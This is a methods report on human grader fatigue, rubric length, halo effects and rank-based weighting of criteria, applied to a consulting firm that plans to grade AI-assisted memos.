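The best evidence on fatigue comes from the TOEFL iBT, an English test in which candidates record spoken answers. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four shift patterns, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 answers, of which 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could check whether a rater was right. Most studies can only check whether marks went up or down.

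Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate and more consistent than those on longer ones. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Raters on shorter shifts or sessions were also more productive, so an evaluator who adds breaks may make up some of the lost grading time.

Two hours worked best among the patterns Ling and colleagues tried, but that does not establish a general limit on attention. Graders of harder material might need a break sooner.

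### Later submissions get lower marks

Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied eight years of ordinary grading at a large American university. Canvas is the software that students there use to submit work and teachers use to grade it. The main comparison used about 4.4 million submissions, from queues of 5 to 60 per grader. They compared each mark with the average for its assignment and adjusted for the student's background and academic record, and for the grader.

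The table shows how marks for later submissions differ from marks for the first ten in a grader's queue, in standard deviations. If the marks on an assignment have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of −0.21 means a mark about two points lower.

| Position in the queue | All queues | Queues in roughly random order |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
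| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

Graders also wrote more negative and less polite comments on work they graded later, even after the researchers adjusted for the mark. Students whose work was graded 51st to 60th made about three more regrade requests per 1,000 submissions. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading got worse, not just stricter.

The complaints are weaker evidence than they look, because some may have caused a submission's late position instead of resulting from it. The researchers ordered submissions by when their grades last changed, so a submission moved towards the end of the queue if the grader corrected its mark after a student complained.

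The random-order column also needs some caution, because graders chose that order themselves by jumping around the list. The researchers called an order random when it had little correlation with students' surnames. If a teacher opened the most promising submissions first, marks would fall in the same way even if the teacher wasn't tired.

Canvas lists students alphabetically by surname, and many graders follow that order. When they did, students with surnames from U to Z scored about 0.017 standard deviations lower than they would have in random order, and students from A to E scored about 0.016 higher. The gap between the two groups was 0.6 points out of 100, according to *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), a news article from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI). The gap reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A, which suggests that it was caused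 by the grading order and not the names.

The surname gap is only about a sixth of the difference between the first and last positions in the table. Only 3% of submissions from U to Z students came 51st to 60th, so a late surname does not always mean a very late position. For the consulting firm, whose graders each have 40 memos to read, the effect of position is the larger concern.

Pei told UMSI that the researchers "kind of suspect" fatigue is a major cause. Their paper, then under review at *Management Science*, leaves identifying the mechanism to future laboratory experiments.

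### Three hours of essays without a break

In a much smaller study, marks rose during the session instead of falling. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, had four experienced teachers of English in Iran mark 28 essays on the same topic in about three hours without a break. Their average mark, on a scale from 0 to 9, rose from 4.7 for the first four essays they read to 7.0 for the last four. They wrote 21.6 comments per essay at the start and 14.3 at the end.

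Two teachers marked the essays in order from 1 to 28 and the other two in reverse, so differences between the essays cannot explain the rise in marks. Mahshanian and Shahnazari argue that tired teachers pointed out fewer faults and therefore took off fewer marks. Essays with fewer comments did get higher marks (a correlation of −0.69), and three of the four teachers said afterwards that fatigue had made them more lenient.

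However, comments fell most between the first four essays and the next four, only about 25 minutes into the session, which looks more like teachers settling into a routine than exhaustion. Measured in standard deviations, the rise in marks is also about eight times as large as the fall in the Canvas records, and four teachers are too few to show how large such an effect usually is. The essays had no true scores, so the later marks might even have been fairer.

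Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe an earlier study by Drave, in which three raters marked essays on screen for four hours. The raters said they were tired, but Drave found no sign of fatigue in their marks.

The two studies may have found opposite effects because tired graders overlook things. Graders who deduct for faults will mark too high when they miss some, while those who give credit for merits will mark too low. Neither study tested this explanation, but if so, it would matter for the memo rubric. A grader who skims a memo might wrongly answer no to "names the source of each market estimate", and might also fail to notice that one of the estimates is wrong.

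### Tweets and short stories

People who label data for AI developers do shorter and more repetitive work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches, and their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot.

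The students had other reasons to do worse. The fifth batch, where agreement fell most sharply, overlapped with the end of a university quarter, when students have many tests and deadlines. The last batch took them a month. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart.

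Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy and standards. The students may also have talked to one another while labelling. For each of 901 tweets, all three entered their labels within the same minute, so they may often have been sitting together. The software hid their labels from one another but could not prevent conversation. If they did talk, their early agreement was inflated, and their care may have declined less than kappa did.

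*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found little sign of fatigue in graders comparing short stories, a task that takes longer than labelling tweets. Seven undergraduates read 60 pairs of AI-written stories and answered six questions about each pair. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, and their pace stayed steady throughout. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed some answers and two said "maybe".

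At that pace the whole job takes about five hours, and the students had seven days to do it, so they had little reason to exhaust themselves. Their steady pace also doesn't show whether they were accurate. Any two of them agreed on 53.8% of judgements, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Whatever the cause, agreement that low would have made a loss of accuracy in the later pairs very hard to detect.

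### From short answers to hour-long work

Unlike *GDPval*, none of these studies had experts grade professional work that takes an hour to judge. The TOEFL raters listened to short recordings. The teachers in Iran spent about six minutes on each essay, and the students labelled most tweets in under half a minute. The Canvas records cover subjects from engineering to the humanities, but they come from teaching staff grading coursework.

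Long professional outputs could tire graders more or less than short ones. A legal brief is more interesting than a long run of tweets, so boredom may set in later. But the grader has to keep the whole argument in mind while checking its parts, and a lapse in the third hour may affect an entire brief instead of one label. The closest evidence is Schipper's record of his own standard slipping over an evening of safety reports, which covers only one person. The firm could reasonably start with two-hour sessions, but it should test them on its own graders.

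### Changes that look like fatigue

A change in marks over time can have at least four causes other than fatigue. One is that graders learn, so their first few judgements may be their worst. To measure this, Davis (2014) had raters of spoken English score 100 answers in each of three sessions after a training session, and compared their scores with established reference scores. If accuracy rises in such a study, practice has outweighed any fatigue.

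Standards can also drift while the grader stays alert. Someone who has read 30 mediocre memos may come to regard mediocre as normal and give a 3 where they once gave a 2. A contrast effect is more immediate and makes a decent memo seem poor after an excellent one. Pei and colleagues cite related hiring research in which candidates were less likely to pass if the evaluator had been generous to the previous candidate.

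Finally, a grader may settle for an answer that is good enough, a habit psychologists call satisficing. A bored or badly paid grader can do this from the first memo, and rest will not help. Too many criteria at once can also overload even a rested grader.

The table shows what an evaluator would expect to see in each case. The middle column covers outputs whose correct scores the evaluator already knows.

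| Cause | Errors on outputs with known scores | After a night's rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Increase during a session | Fall back |
| Learning | Decrease, mostly early on | Stay low |
| Drifting standard | Marks move in one direction, but the order of the outputs stays about right | Remain until the grader rereads the rubric and examples |
| Contrast | Depend on the quality of the output just before | Continue |
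| Settling for good enough | Can be high from the start | Continue unless the evaluator changes the pay, the task or the checks |

These causes can occur together, and two of them can cancel out. If a grader gets more accurate through learning but less accurate through fatigue, accuracy may stay flat all day, and the evaluator will miss the improvement a break would have brought.

### Tests that can separate them

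The most informative test is to add outputs with known scores to the grading queue. The firm could take four memos from its pilot, have senior staff agree on the right answer for every criterion, and mix the memos in with the others so that graders can't recognise them. Each grader would grade one at the start and one at the end of the first session, and the other two at the start and end of the last. Errors that increase within a session suggest fatigue, while a change between the first and last sessions suggests learning or drift. Graders should get the four memos in different orders, in case one is harder than the rest.

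With 25 criteria, each grader would make 50 judgements on known memos at the start of sessions and 50 at the end. If one grader got 5 wrong at the start and 10 wrong at the end, the gap could easily be due to chance, which often produces one that large. If all three graders did the same, the totals would be 15 errors in 150 at the start and 30 in 150 at the end, and chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. The halo effect would make the evidence somewhat weaker. The four extra memos add 10% to the grading.

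Hidden repeats need no known scores. The grader marks the same output twice, early and late, without being told, and the evaluator compares the two sets of marks. This measures consistency, not accuracy, because a grader can make the same mistake twice. The method works well for tweets and spoken answers, but an expert who has spent half an hour on a memo will probably recognise it the next day and may repeat the earlier marks from memory.

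For long outputs, it is easier to vary each output's position between graders. If one grader reads a memo early and another reads it late, the firm can compare early and late marks across the same set of memos. Mahshanian and Shahnazari did this by having half their teachers grade in reverse order. With only two orders, however, most essays still have the same neighbours, so a separate shuffle for each grader protects better against contrast effects.

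Grading the memos in random order keeps fatigue from favouring one group, though graders still get just as tired. Suppose a grader read the 20 memos written without AI first and then the 20 AI-assisted ones. AI would appear to make the memos worse if marks fell as grading went on, as in the Canvas records, and better if marks rose, as they did in Iran. Shuffling the memos turns most of this bias into random error, which makes the result less precise.

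An evaluator can test whether breaks help by randomly assigning graders to different session lengths and comparing their errors on outputs whose correct grades are already known. Learning and contrast effects should be similar across the groups, so a difference in errors late in the grading would suggest that the schedule caused it. The firm has only three graders, too few for such a test, but a company with a hundred could run one at little extra cost.

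### Warning signs in the grading log

Time per output, which grading software can record from when a grader opens an output and enters each mark, is the easiest sign of fatigue to log but one of the hardest to interpret. A grader may speed up because of practice, and one who keeps a steady pace may have stopped thinking. The students who labelled tweets went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. Their speed was nearly the same on tweets where they agreed and tweets where they did not.

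Comments are a better sign of a grader's attention, since someone who has stopped reading closely will find it hard to write specific ones. The firm could ask graders to justify their scores on a few important criteria in one sentence each, and check whether the sentences get shorter or start to repeat. Some decline after the first few memos is normal, as it was in Iran.

Long runs of identical answers are another sign of fatigue, but the evaluator has to compare them with what chance would produce. A grader who says yes to 80% of memos will give runs of about three identical answers on average, even when judging each memo carefully. In the Setswana data, shuffling the final labels would give an average run of about 1.6. The students' averages rose from around 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, though a change in the mix of tweets could account for part of that rise.

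With many criteria per output, the firm can also check whether a grader's scores on different criteria become more alike during the day, which would suggest a growing halo effect. Asking graders how tired they feel takes almost no effort, but Drave's raters felt tired without any visible effect on their marks.

None of these signs is good enough to justify throwing marks away, but the evaluator can use them to decide which marks to check. If a grader's comments dwindle after the thirtieth memo, a rested colleague can regrade three or four of the later memos blind, along with a few early ones for comparison. The rule for regrading belongs in the firm's registered plan.

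### A schedule for the forty memos

If reading a memo takes five minutes and scoring it on 25 criteria takes another 25 minutes, a grader can finish four memos in a two-hour session. The 40 memos then take ten sessions, or a little over three days at three sessions a day. The four known memos add two hours for each grader.

Someone who is not grading can divide the memos into ten sets of four, each with two AI-assisted memos and two written without AI. Every session then has equal numbers of both, so a bad afternoon affects both groups about equally. The first grader starts with set 1, the second with set 4 and the third with set 7. All three work through the list in order, and after set 10 the second and third go back to set 1 to grade the sets they skipped. The order within each set should be random and different for every grader.

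Breaks help with fatigue, but a schedule that stretches over weeks gives graders' standards more time to drift. The three graders should therefore work in the same week, and they should not discuss a memo until all three have finished it. Davis had raters review the rubric and listen to example answers at the start of each session. The firm's graders could spend ten minutes on the rubric and two memos that senior staff have already marked. UMSI reports that the Canvas researchers also suggest sharing the work among more graders. This would give each grader fewer memos, but each new expert needs training and brings another personal standard.

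## How many criteria can one grader judge at a time?

Rest will not help a grader who has too many criteria to judge in a single reading. In its 2001 language framework, the Council of Europe warns that more than four or five categories begin to overload assessors and that seven is the upper limit. It calls this "received wisdom" and cites no experiment. Experiments show that graders judge less well when they rate many broad qualities together, but none has established a limit of five. Physicians have also coped with 40 criteria at once when each was a simple yes-or-no check.

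### From fourteen categories to five

The framework lists 14 qualities that an examiner could judge in a speaking test, such as fluency, precision and turn-taking (though it gives the total as 12). The Council of Europe considers this far too many and shows how a Swiss research project cut them to five for rating videos of language learners. The project merged general range and vocabulary range into "range", grammatical accuracy and vocabulary control into "accuracy", and turn-taking and cooperation into "interaction". It kept fluency and coherence unchanged and dropped the other six, including precision and pronunciation.

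Dropping pronunciation gives an examiner less to listen for, but merging two categories mostly just reduces the number of scores to record. An examiner who scores "accuracy" must still notice both bad grammar and wrong words, then decide privately how to balance them. If the consulting firm grouped its 25 criteria under five headings, its scoresheet would be much shorter, but its graders would still have as much to look for in each memo.

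### Two qualities or seven

The most direct evidence comes from a study in paramedic training, *Selecting and Simplifying* (Tavares, Ginsburg and Eva, 2016), in which experienced examiners rated videos of paramedics at work. Half the examiners rated seven dimensions of performance, such as communication and decision making. The other half rated only two dimensions, history gathering (finding out what had happened to the patient) and procedural skill.

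An earlier thesis version of the study, *The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour* (Tavares, 2014), gives more detail. The 85 examiners watched three nine-minute videos, which they could not pause, and named each relevant behaviour aloud as they saw it. Two experienced raters had already listed everything there was to notice, rewinding the videos as often as they liked.

Examiners who rated two dimensions noticed 36.2% of the behaviours relevant to procedural skill, compared with 23.5% for those who rated seven. For history gathering, the figures were 38.6% and 24.0%. The examiners who rated two dimensions also agreed more with each other. On the two dimensions that everyone rated, the average score of ten examiners had a reliability of 0.56 in the two-dimension group and 0.42 in the seven-dimension group. By the standard formula for pooling raters, about 18 examiners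 rating seven dimensions would be needed to match ten rating two. But the same formula gives a single examiner a reliability of only about 0.11 with two dimensions and 0.07 with seven, so most of the disagreement remained even with two dimensions.

In interviews, some examiners who had to rate seven dimensions said they concentrated on the ones they thought most important, while others looked for whatever was easiest to spot or only for mistakes. Some realised only afterwards that they had ignored part of the task. Examiners who ignore different things are in effect judging different performances, which could explain the lower agreement. The firm faces the same risk with a long rubric, because each grader may skip different criteria without saying so.

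One remedy is to divide the criteria among several people. Tavares, Sadowski and Eva (2018), in *Asking for Less and Getting More*, had 87 paramedic educators rate four videos and say what feedback they would give. Some rated all six dimensions on the form, and others rated only two. The researchers then made full sets of ratings by randomly combining those of three people who had each rated a different pair of dimensions.

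Educators with six dimensions made four or five comments on each, while those with two made between six and nine. Of the 23 educators with six dimensions, 16 left out at least one dimension when commenting on a video, compared with 5 of the 21 combined sets. Reliability was 0.56 for educators who rated everything and 0.74 for the combined sets. Part of that gain may come from combining three people's opinions in each score. The consulting firm could divide its criteria among its three graders in the same way, but each memo would then have only one opinion on each criterion instead of three.

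The longer form made marks less consistent but barely changed the averages. One video, for example, averaged 5.4 out of 7 from educators who rated six dimensions and 5.2 from the combined sets. If that also holds for memos, a long rubric would make it harder for the firm to detect an effect of AI, but would not bias the comparison.

An older experiment on recruitment partly supports these findings. Gaugler and Thornton (1989), in *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy*, trained 131 undergraduates to rate people in simulated work exercises on three, six or nine dimensions. Students with few dimensions gave more accurate ratings and were better at matching behaviours to dimensions. Unlike the paramedic examiners, students with few dimensions observed the behaviour no more accurately than those with many.

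Overload is a natural explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) reviewed six studies. Rating fewer dimensions improved the quality of assessment in three of them, all led by Tavares, but none of the four studies that measured mental workload found that it fell. Some of those four timed how quickly raters switched off a buzzing device on their arm, which may be too crude a measure. Tavares does report that examiners' own estimates of their workload differed depending on whether they rated two dimensions or seven.

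### Why ten scores can hold the information of three

The halo effect limits what a firm gains from a long list of criteria, even if its graders never feel overloaded. Scores on different criteria can also be correlated without a halo effect, since a consultant who researches carefully may write carefully too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, therefore counts as halo only the correlation beyond what real differences in ability explain. In the paramedic research, Tavares chose history gathering and procedural skill partly because they were less closely related than most pairs on the form, though their scores still had a correlation of 0.66 in earlier use.

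Correlated scores overlap, so ten criteria can be equivalent to fewer than three unrelated ones. Suppose a grader scores memos on ten criteria, with each criterion's scores rescaled to a variance of 1. If the criteria were unrelated, the average of the ten scores would have a variance of 1/10. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance is 1/10 + (9/10) × r. With r = 0.3, this is 0.37, the same variance as the average of 1/0.37, or about 2.7, unrelated scores. In general, k criteria are equivalent by this measure to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) unrelated ones.

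| Correlation between criteria | Worth of 5 criteria | Worth of 10 criteria | Worth of 25 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the scores on different criteria have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, going from 10 criteria to 25 adds about as much information as a third of one unrelated score. It would also add 1,800 judgements for the firm. The five criteria in the benchmark of AI agents' consulting work all had correlations of at least 0.45 with one another, so together they gave at most as much information as 1.8 unrelated scores.

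These figures apply only to the total score. A criterion that adds almost nothing to it may still be the only one that catches an invented source.

Because three people grade each memo, the firm can estimate how much of the correlation is halo. Suppose one grader's scores for evidence and prose correlate at 0.6, but her scores for evidence and a colleague's scores for prose correlate at only 0.4. Real differences between memos would contribute to both figures, so the extra 0.2 probably comes from her overall impression of each memo. This method will miss any halo that all three graders share, for example if they all liked a memo's elegant opening page.

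AI graders have a similar problem. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten models on summaries, conversations and stories that people had already scored on several qualities. They compared each model's accuracy on texts of even quality with its accuracy on uneven texts, which were much better or worse in one respect than in others. A grader that lets one quality affect its score for another will do worse on the uneven texts, and every model did worse on them for at least some qualities. GPT-5.4 mini did best overall, but even its correlation with human scores was about 0.2 lower on uneven news summaries than on even ones.

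Li and Chaturvedi conclude that the human scores were probably less affected, because people agreed about as well on uneven texts as on the others. But people biased by the same halo effect would also agree, and neither this check nor the firm's would detect that bias.

A grader's impression can also come from information outside the work. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an AI model rated a business model 12 to 13 percentage points higher when told that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed it.

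Shortening the list of criteria does not seem to help graders tell the remaining ones apart. The students in Gaugler and Thornton's experiment separated three dimensions no better than nine. When Tavares and colleagues divided the dimensions among three people, the scores on different dimensions became slightly more alike, whereas removing a halo effect should make them less alike. The grader's profession may matter more. Sagie and Magnezy, in *Assessor type, number of distinguishable dimension categories, and assessment centre construct validity*, found that psychologists' ratings of job candidates reflected all the dimensions on the form, while managers' ratings fitted a different pattern.

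### Yes-or-no checks

Clinical examiners often choose between a global rating scale and a checklist. On a global rating scale, they judge the whole performance or broad traits such as history taking, as *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* explains. On a checklist, they record whether the candidate did each listed item. The paramedic studies used rating scales, so their results may not apply to checklists. Even the Council of Europe accepts that many of its 14 qualities could go on a general checklist.

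Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, tested checklists much longer than the supposed limit of seven items. They gave 57 emergency physicians and senior trainees four ten-minute videos of a medical student examining patients. Each physician used a 20-item checklist for two videos and a 40-item one for the other two. The long checklists added 20 items to the 20 core items on the short ones.

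On the core items, the physicians matched an expert panel's answers 85.6% of the time with the short lists and 84.5% with the long ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did about as well on the extra items, so they made about 34 correct judgements per video with a long list and about 17 with a short one. Agreement between physicians did not differ significantly either. However, the physicians worked unsupervised, and some may have replayed the videos despite instructions to watch only once.

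The difference from the paramedic studies may come from how much each criterion covers. Procedural skill was a single entry on the paramedic form, but each video contained between 32 and 40 behaviours relevant to it. An examiner had to notice them, weigh them against one another and turn the result into a mark from 1 to 7. A checklist item usually covers one behaviour, and the person who designed the list decides how much it counts. Marking forty such items may therefore take no more work than giving a few broad ratings.

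Long checklists can still strain a grader. Hurley and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Vu and colleagues, with checklists of 5 to 30 items, in which observers agreed less when the list was longer. Those observers were also playing the patients while they watched. Paravattil and Wilby describe a small study in which examiners with checklists of 21 or 22 items responded more slowly to the buzzing device than trainee anaesthetists did during demanding work.

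A shorter checklist can also give better scores because of which items it keeps. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) used data from an examination of 155 medical students to compare full checklists of about 20 items with only the items that helped to tell competing diagnoses apart. Recording was more accurate on the selected items (a kappa of 0.84, against 0.75 for the full lists), and the scores were slightly more reliable. Both sets of scores came from the same examination, so the choice of items probably explains the gain better than a lighter workload does.

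Turning a criterion into a yes-or-no question does not always make it easier to judge. A grader can check "Names the source of each market estimate" by looking for the sources in the memo. But "Is the argument persuasive?" takes much the same thought whether the answer is yes or no or a score from 0 to 4. The yes-or-no version only saves the grader from choosing between neighbouring scores. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tried to reduce that effort by having people choose between "A wins", "tie" and "B wins", while its AI grader used a five-point scale. The paper did not test whether this made the judgement easier.

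### One criterion after another

The paramedic examiners had to watch for everything at once because they could not pause the video. A grader can read a memo for the recommendation, go back for the evidence and then check the sources, considering fewer criteria at a time than the form lists. Tavares and colleagues leave open whether one grader making several passes would do as well as several graders who each judge a few dimensions.

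Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with two AI graders from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text had followed its instructions. The researchers measured agreement with people by a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.17 when it answered all the questions at once and 0.46 when it answered each one separately. Llama's agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.45. Both models answered yes too often when they answered all the questions at once.

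Separate questions helped less, and less consistently, for essays. In Li and Chaturvedi's experiments, scoring one quality at a time clearly reduced the influence of other qualities in one of three models and made little difference in the other two. Telling a model to ignore the other qualities did not reliably help.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that more complex criteria tend to lower agreement between AI graders and people. But they suggested complexity as an explanation for differences between essay tasks and did not vary it in a controlled way. On the essay task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more on four of five separate qualities than on the overall score, as the researchers expected, but Llama agreed with people most on the overall score. These results are weak evidence about today's models and even weaker evidence about human graders.

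Every pass takes time, so the firm's graders can practically make two or three passes through a two-page memo, but not 25. A grader could make the broad judgements after one careful reading, then answer the factual questions by looking up each point in the memo.

### What the number five rests on

The experiments compared two criteria with six or seven, and three with six and nine. None compared four with five, or five with eight, so they cannot show that judgement suddenly gets worse after the fifth criterion. Tavares and colleagues presume that two and six are points on a continuum. Someone rating a live performance on broad scales would do well to keep the list short. Five criteria is a reasonable compromise between coverage and attention, but four or six would be as easy to defend.

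Limited memory is a weaker reason to stop at five criteria when graders can reread the work, as they can with a memo. A better reason is that scores on different criteria overlap. If scores on the firm's broad criteria have a correlation of 0.3, going from five criteria to ten would require 600 more judgements and add the equivalent of only 0.4 unrelated scores. If the correlation is 0.1, those judgements would add the equivalent of 1.7 unrelated scores, and a longer list might be worth the work.

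Neither reason limits the number of factual checks to five. The firm could have its graders score a handful of broad qualities, such as the soundness of the recommendation and whether the memo could go to the client, and answer yes or no to a longer list of specific points. The length of that list depends mainly on the hours available and how many of the points matter to the client.

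## How does ranking the criteria decide which ones stay?

The consulting firm can ask experts to rank the criteria by their importance to its client. The ranking helps the firm decide where to cut the list and how to weight the criteria it keeps. But the firm cannot choose criteria by importance alone, because one that every memo meets is no use for comparing memos, even if it is vital to the client.

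### From 25 candidates to a ranked ten

The firm begins by merging duplicates among its 25 criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which tests whether AI can learn experts' criteria from their comments on a text, has a sensible rule for this. Criteria that differ only in wording or examples become one, but those that reflect distinct concerns stay separate, even if that makes the list longer. "Explains the main risks" and "says what could go wrong" are duplicates, while "names the source of each market estimate" and "uses recent estimates" are not. Suppose merging removes six criteria.

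Another nine are requirements that a memo either meets or fails, such as keeping to two pages, copying the sales figures correctly and citing only sources that exist. The firm removes these before the ranking and checks them separately, mostly with a clerk's help. The separate check prevents elegant prose from offsetting an invented source in a total score.

Three experts then rank the remaining ten criteria without seeing one another's lists. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes how, in AI grading, people who see a machine's score before forming their own view often accept it even when it is wrong. A junior consultant who sees a partner's ranking may well do the same. The firm averages the three ranks for each criterion.

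| Criterion | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the recommendation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Fit between evidence and conclusion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Treatment of the main risks | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Realism of the market estimates | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Readiness to go to the client | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Comparison with a second country | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.0 |
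| Practical next steps | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Clarity of structure | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Tone towards a doubtful reader | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.0 |
| Usefulness of tables | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |

A cut after the fifth criterion would be hard to defend here because the fifth, sixth and seventh are almost tied. Expert B could reverse the order of the fifth and seventh by swapping them on one list. The gaps after the fourth and seventh criteria are clearer.

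Averages can also hide a disagreement. Expert B ranked the comparison with a second country eighth, while the others ranked it fifth. Before dropping this criterion, the firm should ask B why, since B may have read it differently or may know that the client has already ruled out most countries.

Asking whether each criterion matters is easier than ranking the criteria, but it rarely shortens the list. In a common version, Lawshe's content validity ratio (1975), experts vote on whether each criterion is essential. The ratio is the number of "essential" votes minus half the panel size, divided by half the panel size. If four of five experts call a criterion essential, it scores (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. Aich and colleagues applied the ratio to 60 rubrics using their panel of AI-simulated experts, and in 12 of the rubrics every criterion got the same score, which gave no basis for choosing between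 them.

Ratings on a scale have a similar weakness. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), machine learning experts rated criteria for AI-written research plans from 1 (contradicts the research goal) to 5 (a must-have). The average was 4.3, and the experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. These ratings suggest that the criteria are good, but they are little help to someone who has to drop half of them. The ratings were high partly because the criteria had already been selected for importance. An AI model wrote 15 candidates for each research goal, with instructions to include only must-haves, and a second model cut them to ten by removing items that broke its guidelines or overlapped with others.

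Ranking criteria forces experts to make trade-offs, as dividing a fixed total does, but with less arithmetic. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to split 100% among the criteria for each part of a thesis, so a supervisor could raise one criterion's weight only by lowering another's.

### Swing weighting

An expert asked "How important is clear structure?" may answer for memos in general, but the firm needs an answer for the memos it will receive. If even its weakest consultant writes a well-organised memo, better structure can add little, even if structure is important in general.

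Swing weighting deals with this by asking how much it would matter to go from worst to best on each criterion. The expert imagines a memo that is as bad on each of the ten criteria as any memo the firm is likely to get. She chooses one criterion to raise to the best level the firm is likely to see, and that criterion ranks first. She then chooses from the other nine, and continues until all ten are ranked.

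To turn the order into weights, she gives the first swing 100 points and scores the others against it. If raising the recommendation is worth 100 points, raising the evidence 60 and raising the presentation 40, the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the three branches of the memo tree. In their 1994 article *SMARTS and SMARTER*, Edwards and Barron built this question into a method called SMARTS to correct an earlier method, in which people judged importance without considering the range of the options.

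The answers depend on the range of quality the expert has in mind, and AI can change that range. A partner who remembers memos from five years ago may picture a badly written one and see a large swing in prose. But if half of the consultants now have an AI system that writes fluently, the worst memo may read quite well. The experts should therefore read a few recent memos, some written with AI and some without, before they answer.

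### Rank-order centroid weights

Ranking criteria is easier than assigning them points. In an overview of rank-based weights, Roszkowska notes that people are usually surer of their ranks than of their weights and agree on ranks more easily. Edwards and Barron's simpler variant, SMARTER, calculates the weights from the ranking alone. They estimated that it performs about 98% as well as the full method.

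The calculation is easiest to see with three criteria. The firm knows that the first should weigh at least as much as the second, the second at least as much as the third, and that the weights must add up to 1. Many sets of weights fit, and they lie between three extremes:

- all the weight on the first criterion (1, 0, 0)
- an equal split between the first two (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- an equal split among all three (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

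Rank-order centroid weights are the average of these extremes. The first criterion gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.611, the second gets (1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.278, and the third gets 0.111.

With n criteria there are n extremes, and the extreme that splits the weight among the top i criteria gives each of them 1/i. The criterion ranked k receives weight only from the extremes that include it, which are those from k to n. Its average weight is therefore

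(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n).

For the top criterion of ten, the sum in brackets is 2.929, so the weight is 0.293. The table compares the resulting weights with equal weights and with those from the sum reciprocal method, which fall less steeply from rank to rank. That method gives the criterion ranked k a value of 1/k + (n + 1 − k)/n, then scales the values to add up to 100%.

| Rank | Equal weights | Rank-order centroid | Sum reciprocal |
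|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29.3% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 19.3% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 10% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 10% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 10% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Top five together | 50% | 82% | 75% |

If the centroid weights are right, the firm could halve its list and keep 82% of the weight. But the formula uses only the order of the criteria, and it treats every set of weights that fits that order as equally likely. It would give the same 82% whether the experts considered the top criterion ten times as important as the bottom one or barely more important. It also gives the fifth and seventh criteria clearly different weights, 8.5% and 4.8%, though the experts hardly distinguished them. The firm could instead give the three nearly tied criteria, fifth through seventh,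 their average weight of 6.6% each.

### How much the exact weights matter

Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas that turn ranks into weights. All three worked well for identifying the best option, and the centroid formula was the most accurate. But such comparisons depend on what researchers assume about people's true weights, which nobody can observe directly.

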